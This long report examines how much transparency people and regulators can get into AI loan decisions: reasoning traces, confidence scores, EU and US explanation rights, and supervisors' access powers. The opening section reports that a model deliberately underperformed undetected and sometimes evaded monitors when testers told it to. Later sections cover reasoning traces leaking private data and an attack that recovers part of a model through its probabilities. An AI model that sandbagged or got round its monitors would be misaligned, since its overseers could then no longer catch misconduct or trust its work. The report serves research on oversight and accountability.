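OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in the trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the traces, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the working-memory argument. But *Astra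 Is Hard to Monitor* points out that Astra can do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning, so the range of such tasks is growing.

OpenAI stresses that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging, but to the extent that the flags depended on traces, less revealing traces would also have reduced their number.

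People disagree about the cause of the decline. Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it repeats some of its internal processing before it writes the next piece of text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that this leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language, and reports OpenAI's reply that it limited the technique to keep the rest legible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than the architecture. Public readers are an unlikely cause, since OpenAI has never shown them the raw traces of its hosted models. Withholding traces may remove one source of pressure on them, but they have become less informative anyway.

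### Personal data that appears only in the trace

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models that act as personal assistants and found that their traces often contained sensitive data about the user. Letting the models reason for longer made their final answers more cautious but put more private data in the traces. Attackers could extract some of this data, and the models accidentally included some in their answers.

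*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extended this to people in Keller's position, whose confidential records a model holds while it talks to someone else. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies exposed protected information when the trace was counted too. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers but exposed them in half of its replies once traces were included. The larger of two Gemma 4 models did so in only 3%.

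Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. The lender therefore can't protect Keller by adding a line to the prompt, and would have to redact the trace afterwards. Redaction is difficult too, because most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records. A filter that searches for the German word for "psychiatrist" could miss the bill.

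Encryption keeps casual readers out, but it also prevents the lender from searching its traces for Keller's name if Keller asks what it holds. The lender can't remove a single sentence from an encrypted trace either. It can only delete the whole trace, including reasoning that the applicant might later want unlocked.

### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for new capabilities. They begin with the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. Their argument is clearly strong where the law depends on a state of mind. Fraud, for instance, requires an intention to deceive. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* suggests that such laws may need new doctrines before courts can apply them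 to AI agents. Under any such doctrine, a readable trace would be a natural place to look for evidence of intent.

But courts can often hold someone responsible without it. Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, notes that no court has yet decided how the main federal hacking statute applies to advanced AI models, but finds useful precedents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 another court found that a claimant had adequately alleged intent against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Both courts focused on the people or company behind the software and did not have to establish any reasoning by the software itself. The applicant's claim against the lender could work in the same way.

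The case for readable traces is stronger when the aim is to stop harm in time. OpenAI concluded that its current trace monitoring, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. As Henry observes, this supports monitoring what models write, but investigators still had little besides the agents' own text to go on. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but has not specified the limit. Outsiders can't hold the company to that promise without knowing the limit.

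Using traces as evidence in court could also make them less reliable. If clean traces help companies avoid liability, companies have one more reason to train models to produce them. A rule that requires developers to preserve readable reasoning should therefore also require them to record any training that rewarded or penalised the content of the trace, so that courts can decide how much weight to give a clean one.

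## Confidence scores: what they tell each reader and what they give away

A confidence score is easier to release than a reasoning trace, because a number like 0.81 contains nothing about Keller or the lender's credit policy. But it means little to a reader who doesn't know how the system produced it or how often outputs with similar scores have been right.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can turn these probabilities into a score, such as the probability of the word "refuse". The score doesn't quite measure what the lender wants to know. By the time the model gives its recommendation, its trace already contains the conclusion "I refuse the application", so the word "refuse" is almost certain to follow even if the reasoning was poor. *From token probabilities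 to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains more generally that developers train models to predict the next token, not to judge whether a finished answer is correct, so the raw probabilities are often unreliable. On mathematics questions, combining the probabilities across the whole chain of reasoning did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A separate classifier is a second program that learns from past cases to predict whether the main system is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) built one that reads a forecasting model's internal state. The lender couldn't read that state in a model the developer hosts, but it could train a cruder classifier on its own applications and repayment records.

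The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests a whole number from 0 to 100, where 70 means "moderately confident". The model's reply is also generated text, and it can be badly wrong. When the forecasting model reported 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it reported 75%, it was right only 44% of the time.

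A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Researchers disagree about which is generally better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. The lender's log should therefore record both the 0.81 and how the system produced it.

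### Checking scores against outcomes

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts *N* decisions into *M* bins by their scores, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of decisions that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of decisions in bin *m* and $|B_m|$ is how many there are, so fuller bins count for more. An ECE of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin. For the forecasting model, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093 and the classifier had an ECE of 0.044.

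Suppose the lender's system approves 1,000 loans with 90% confidence. Only 780 of the borrowers repay, so 780 of the approvals were right. The lender then splits all 1,000 by group:

| | Approvals | Confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 90% | 581 | 83% | 7 points |
| Group B | 300 | 90% | 199 | 66% | 24 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 90% | 780 | 78% | 12 points |

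All the decisions fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.12. Someone who saw only this overall figure might correct for it by taking 12 points off every score. Group A's scores would then be 5 points too low, and group B's would still be about 12 points too high. The lender would keep approving too many loans that people in group B can't repay.

The overall ECE can be zero even when the system is less accurate for one group. If 665 approvals in group A and 235 in group B had been right, the system would have been right 900 times out of 1,000 and the ECE would have been zero, but only 78% of group B's approvals would have been right.

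To find this failure, a reader needs the score, the outcome and the group label for each case. The developer may have the scores but not the repayment records. The lender has both, but it can't compare ethnic groups if it doesn't record ethnicity. An applicant has at most their own score and can't compare it with anyone else's.

### What each reader does with a score

The lender can set a threshold on the scores, for example by sending every recommendation below 85% to a senior officer. For this, the lender needs scores that are higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, as well as good calibration. If the system had given all 1,000 approvals a score of 78%, its calibration would have been perfect, but every case would have gone to the senior officer.

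Researchers measure this with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that language models mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. With similar scores, the lender's senior officers would spend much of their time on recommendations that were already right.

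The loan officer uses the score to decide whether to accept a recommendation or open the bank statements. An auditor needs one score per case to compare calibration across groups, although more detailed probabilities may help with other tests.

The applicant might use the confidence score to decide whether to appeal, since a refusal scored 0.55 looks more open to challenge than one scored 0.90. But if refusals were miscalibrated in the same way as the approvals above, an applicant in group B who saw a score of 0.90 would expect a one in ten chance of error when the real chance was about one in three. The score would then discourage the people with the best grounds for appeal. A lender that discloses the score should also disclose how often decisions with that score have proved wrong, by group if it can.

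### Whether people decide better when they see the score

In the experiment closest to the loan case, better calibration made no clear difference to people's decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked 175 people to act as bank loan officers. For each of 20 loans, participants rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the system's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. They earned bonuses for good decisions. Calibration cut the system's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.064 to 0.006, but participants did not follow the calibrated scores more closely than the original ones or trust them more.

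Participants did follow the system more closely when the researchers adjusted the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. For example, if people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system shows 90% when the calibrated score is 80%. The study measured agreement with the system, not whether the loan decisions were better. The adjustment also creates a problem for auditors, because the loan officer sees a deliberately miscalibrated score. The log would have to contain both the calibrated score and the one displayed.

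Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured whether people got the right answer in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions and help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Participants were right 66% of the time without scores and 62% to 65% of the time with them, not a significant difference. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. When the display gave a score for each step of the reasoning, participants clicked links to outside sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. They seem to have used the scores in place of some of the checking that the scores should have encouraged.

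People may also misunderstand the number. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. A loan officer who assumed this would have little reason to open the statements. The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Those who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, while those who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. The effect may have been so small partly because participants made no decision in this experiment.

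People find it hard to notice when an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its average displayed confidence was 80% instead of 70%, reliance on its wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of participants realised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, but they rejected too much good advice, and their results were no better overall.

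Practice can help people interpret confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right across 50 rounds, with immediate feedback after each round. Those who worked with an overconfident AI improved from 55% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. But a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The experiment's scores were also unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have used them to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time.

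Hiding the score doesn't solve the problem, because people then judge the system by how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested this with 301 participants and three older language models. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer, without its score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' own scores, from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

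The researchers also had the models write explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's score, people's estimates were more accurate. People's answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, perhaps because most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. A loan officer who can check the bank statements is in a better position to find one.

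High confidence can even make people less willing to accept an output that accuses someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people a fictitious lie detector's verdicts on written statements, such as accounts of car accidents. Participants departed more from the verdicts as the stated confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. Loan officers might react the same way to a confident warning of fraud.

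*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites more favourable earlier research, in which AI help led to more accurate medical diagnoses when it included confidence scores. In the paper's own study, however, confidence only weakly predicted when participants switched. I think the lender has better reason to use scores to choose which cases need a second look than to expect officers to interpret them. If it does show officers the scores, it should test whether their decisions improve.

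### Copying a model through its probabilities

Outsiders can use token probabilities to copy part of a model, which gives developers a separate reason to restrict them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface, with OpenAI's permission. For two older models this cost less than $20. It also revealed the models' width, a clue to their overall size that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI and Google, which also had a vulnerable model, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

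Knowing one layer of a model is far from having a working copy of it. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of a model, and they saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. They did not settle whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

OpenAI's reasoning models give customers less access to token probabilities than its older models did. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum active until March 2026, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. A customer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview. In January 2026, another customer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the customer also required a fixed answer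 format. On Google's forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* explains that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet provide token probabilities. OpenAI's error message gives no reason, so fear of copying may be only part of the explanation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read its probabilities directly.

If the lender uses a hosted reasoning model, its score of 0.81 is therefore probably either the model's stated confidence or the output of a classifier the lender built. The restriction protects the developer but may leave the lender with a less reliable score. It is also a poor reason to keep the lender's scores secret, because the attack needed detailed probabilities from many specially chosen queries. One rounded number for each of 1,000 past decisions would reveal almost nothing about the model's design.

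### Applicants who tune their files

A visible score could also help people manipulate the system. Suppose the lender's website showed applicants a score as soon as they filled in the form. An applicant could relabel the flatmate's transfers as salary, resubmit, and keep whichever version did best, without becoming any more likely to repay. If many people did this, old repayment data would no longer show what a given score meant, and the scores would become less reliable for honest applicants too. Publishing the threshold for human review would be worse, because a fraudster could aim for an approval just confident enough to avoid review by a senior officer.

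Most of this depends on quick, repeated feedback, which the lender can withhold while still disclosing a score. It could give each applicant one rounded score with the final decision, limit resubmissions and keep the threshold private. It should also welcome some of the changes people make in response, because an applicant who pays off a debt is a better risk and one who documents the flatmate's rent has corrected the file. If relabelling a transfer can change the result, the lender should verify the label, since people could discover this without seeing a score. Having senior officers review a random sample of high-scoring approvals would catch some of the fraud that gets past the threshold.

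## What people affected by an AI decision can obtain

The refused applicant has the lender's letter but none of the records behind it. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, entitles them to a free copy of the personal data the lender holds about them, normally within a month of asking. This includes the bank statements and probably also what the lender's system generated, such as the recommendation and the 0.81.

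The applicant can also ask for an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, at least where Article 22 applies. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. But a loan officer clicked "accept" on this refusal, so the lender will probably reply that a person made the decision.

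### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a similar reply to a woman known in court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked for the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

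The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023, holding that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender would owe her one that it generally couldn't give, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

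The invented lender runs its own screener, so its case differs from SCHUFA's. The applicant would have to argue that the screener's recommendation determines the outcome just as SCHUFA's score did. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI, Article 22 can cover a system that strongly influences a decision even if a human theoretically has a say. The applicant could point to the 98 seconds that the officer took. How often officers overrule the system would be better evidence, but that information is in other people's files, so the applicant may need data from hundreds of cases to establish a right to an explanation of their own.

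### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secret protection, and lost in October 2019. The court found that it was not enough to tell CK that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting".

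The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since losing. CK sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, even though the assessment behind the refusal had concluded that she could not afford €10 a month.

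An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought CK would also need a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers to check this information.

The CJEU's subsequent ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gave CK a right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The agency had to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which data it had used and how. A system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The agency also had to account for the difference between the two results.

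The CJEU reasoned that the explanation is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Giving them a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

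This suits the loan case quite well. The lender could write that rent takes about 45% of the applicant's salary, and that evidence of another €140 a month towards the rent would have changed the recommendation. This explanation is short and doesn't mention Keller. The trace alone can't confirm the €140 claim, so the lender would have to test it by running the application again with that amount added.

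An explanation that is easy to understand may still be hard to check. CK could understand a sentence about how her address affected her score, but without the formula or other people's scores she couldn't tell whether it was true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information in this situation. The ruling requires a truthful explanation, but it doesn't guarantee CK enough material to verify it herself.

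### Who decides what is secret

The lender may object even to the short explanation. An applicant who knows that €140 would have changed the decision can work out the 40% limit in the lender's credit policy, which the lender regards as confidential.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the lender can't decide for itself to withhold information as a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a country can't fix the result of the weighing in advance.

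This is an improvement on OQ's case, where SCHUFA benefited from secrecy and also decided what was secret. But the authority will usually look only after someone complains, and the applicant may not know that anything is missing. The authority also needs enough expertise to understand what it receives. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert to assess a credit score, and a reasoning model on a developer's servers would be considerably harder to assess.

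### Decisions that a person signs off

Under the AI Act, people can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, whether or not a human took part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must significantly affect them, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

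In exchange, the applicant gets a less detailed explanation. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the lender need not explain the logic behind the decision. It could say that the system recommended refusal, that an officer accepted the recommendation and that the main reason was the rent. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Still, an honest account of the system's role might give the applicant the evidence they need for a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

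Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the timetable after the 2026 amendments, which did not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, when the logging duties also start. A lender could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems to which Article 86 can apply. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, which already includes credit scoring. Until a court decides, the applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

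Borrowers may soon need it less. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can obtain an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing. The refusal in the example dates from 12 November, eight days before countries had to apply these rules.

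### What the Uber and Ola drivers obtained

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the GDPR rights in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base. They wanted the data that the companies held about them and an explanation of how software allocated rides, set fares, estimated their risk of fraud and closed their accounts. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data. In 2021 a lower court refused most of the requests for explanations. It accepted, for example, that Uber's staff had taken part in closing accounts, so software alone had not made those decisions.

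The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in closing accounts for suspected fraud, and ordered Uber to explain those decisions. Uber also had to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares, and Ola had to explain its fraud scores and the earnings profiles it used in allocating work. The court was not persuaded that trade secrets justified withholding all of this. But it did not make the companies publish their algorithms, and drivers could see passengers' ratings only in anonymised form.

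The Dutch ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it is probably the applicant's best precedent on whether a loan officer's click counts as human review. Winning doesn't guarantee an explanation, however. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained why it had closed two drivers' accounts, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Ola, which drivers had also sued, closed its British business in 2024.

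The EU's Platform Work Directive should spare later drivers some of this argument. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions about working conditions. These rights also cover decisions that software only supports, and a platform that closes an account must give written reasons.

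EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted the same countries except Lithuania in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, according to Haász. Stawiska (2026) notes in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws while adopting the directive.

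About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Most of them can't yet use the new rights against a platform, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

### Rights in the United States

In the United States, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same for human and automated decisions, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that software made the decision. This avoids the European dispute over whether an officer's click counts as human involvement.

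But the reasons can be very brief. The lender can name a factor, such as rent that is too high for the applicant's income, without explaining how it counted against them. The applicant would not learn that €140 a month could have changed the result, and the Act gives them no right to human review.

California has gone further with rules on automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, which its privacy agency finalised in September 2025. People will be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output, and sometimes to opt out. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they can interpret the output, consider it alongside other information and change the decision, so quickly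 clicking to approve the output might not be enough.

The applicant would probably gain little from these rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, including much of what a lender collects for a personal loan. A rejected tenant or job candidate has more to gain, although the business can still withhold trade secrets.

In the best-known American case on a secret score, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years, referring to high-risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the developer kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers and criminal records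 used by the tool, and partly because the judge had other reasons for it.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing scores to include a warning that the method is secret and that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

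The weakness of the Wisconsin reasoning is that correct answers can still produce a wrong score if the tool weighs them badly. The judges couldn't check the weights either, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case would at least have put the disputed information before a court. But that ruling concerned credit, and separate EU rules govern personal data in criminal cases.

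### Explanations chosen by the lender

Even a truthful explanation may not help the applicant, because the lender chooses which truth to tell. Suppose that the 40% limit really did decide the case. All of these statements would then be accurate:

| What the lender could say | What the applicant could do |
|---|---|
| "We would have approved you on a salary of €3,250." | Ask for a raise |
| "We would have approved you with a rent of €1,160." | Move |
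| "We would have approved you with another €140 a month towards the rent." | Point out that a flatmate already pays €600 |

Only the last statement helps the applicant find the mistake. The lender could honestly choose one of the others, since salary is an obvious thing to mention, but it also has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't invite a complaint. It would be better if the applicant could name a change and have the lender run the application again with it. The applicant could then ask what happens if the system counts the flatmate's transfers, without having to trust the lender's choice of explanation.

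The applicant also has to do a lot of work for little gain. CK won her first judgment in October 2019, but her case was still unresolved in February 2025, when the CJEU told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. The phone contract would have cost her €120 a year. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. Few people will do this over one refusal, so a company can give poor explanations for a long time before anyone challenges it.

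Even a patient applicant can't detect some kinds of unfairness. For example, the screener might count a flatmate's transfers as income towards the rent for nine out of ten applicants with German surnames, but for only five out of ten with Turkish surnames. A refused applicant with a Turkish surname would get a clear explanation about rent and salary. If they noticed the missing transfers, the lender could correct their file and apologise for what looked like an isolated error.

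The lender can usually leave the guess about Keller out of the explanation, but sometimes the guess is wrong. If Keller still lives in the flat and now pays in cash, the applicant needs to know that the system assumed otherwise. An authority or court could weigh the applicant's need against Keller's privacy, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't require anyone to ask Keller. Keller also has a right to request data from the lender, but that right is of little use if Keller has never heard of the lender.

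### Pooling requests

Unions and other representatives can take over much of the work of making access requests and compare the answers. Uber and Ola argued that drivers' coordinated requests abused data protection law, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this. In France, more than 170 Uber drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Their complaints led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €10 million in January 2024, partly for making access requests unnecessarily complicated. The Platform Work Directive entitles representatives to information about the algorithms and to expert help, which larger platforms must pay for.

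The legal basis for such campaigns could weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could try to use such a rule against a union that wants its members' records for a pay dispute.

Borrowers have no union, but some have pooled their files. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA, run by AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, asked people to request their credit records from SCHUFA and donate them. More than 2,000 did. Journalists who analysed the records found that SCHUFA had rated some people as an increased risk although their files contained nothing negative. A single file could not have shown whether this was an isolated mistake. Because the donors were volunteers, the analysis couldn't establish how common the problem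 was among the public.

A similar campaign against the invented lender would attract mostly people the lender had refused. To detect discrimination, the organisers would also need the files of similar people who got loans, and those people have little reason to ask for an explanation. The campaign would also collect many bank statements containing payments from people like Keller who had never agreed to take part. It could reduce that risk by collecting only the refusal reasons and a few figures from each file, but it might miss the flatmate's transfers.

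## What regulators can demand

A regulator can obtain files that no volunteer campaign could collect, including those of people who got loans. Suppose the national financial supervisor hears that the lender's screener treats applicants with Turkish surnames less favourably. The EU's AI Act generally makes financial supervisors the "market surveillance authorities" for AI that financial firms use in their services, so this supervisor would enforce the Act's rules on the screener.

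### From logs to source code

The supervisor would probably start with the logs. Under Article 21 of the Act, an authority that makes a reasoned request can get the documentation showing that a high-risk system complies, along with the logs the system generates automatically. The provider has to hand over only the logs it controls, and the duty to keep logs has the same limit. The article doesn't mention reasoning traces. If the log has four lines per application, the supervisor gets those lines but not the trace, unless it can argue that it needs the trace to judge compliance.

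Article 74 goes further, giving the supervisor full access to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the supervisor's tasks require. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities can exercise some of their powers remotely. The lender bought a ready-made model, so it may have no training data of its own. But it may have tested the screener on old applications, and those tests would show whether anyone compared results across groups.

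According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the supervisor can have the source code only as a last resort. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies, and it must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Reading the screener's code might reveal a fault that drops some transfers from the bank statements, but not how the developer's model treats surnames.

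To get information about a general-purpose model, the supervisor may need help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Under Article 75, a national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the information if it has made every appropriate effort to get it and still can't finish its investigation. The office must respond within 30 days, but it sends only what it considers relevant. This is the closest the Act comes to bringing the lender's and the developer's records together.

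*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in simulated audits that the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to a model's internals for measuring a gap between two groups. To investigate whether surnames affect decisions, the supervisor might learn more by resubmitting thousands of applications with different names than by reading the code.

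An equality body may suspect discrimination before the financial supervisor does, but it may not have engineers. Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation kept under the Act. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether someone's rights were violated, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The authority must do this within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

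The Commission has separate powers over the developer. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. It can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

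Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against intrusion, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

The supervisor can't use most of these powers until the credit-scoring rules start in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how authorities use them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how far it will go. The data protection authority is best placed to act on a credit refusal in November 2026, because the GDPR already lets it order the lender to provide any information it needs for its tasks and to give access to the personal data involved.

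### What California and New York make companies report

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI, California's and New York's, mainly require companies to send in reports, whereas European authorities can ask for records. Both state laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which leaves out the lender. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, and on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

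| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
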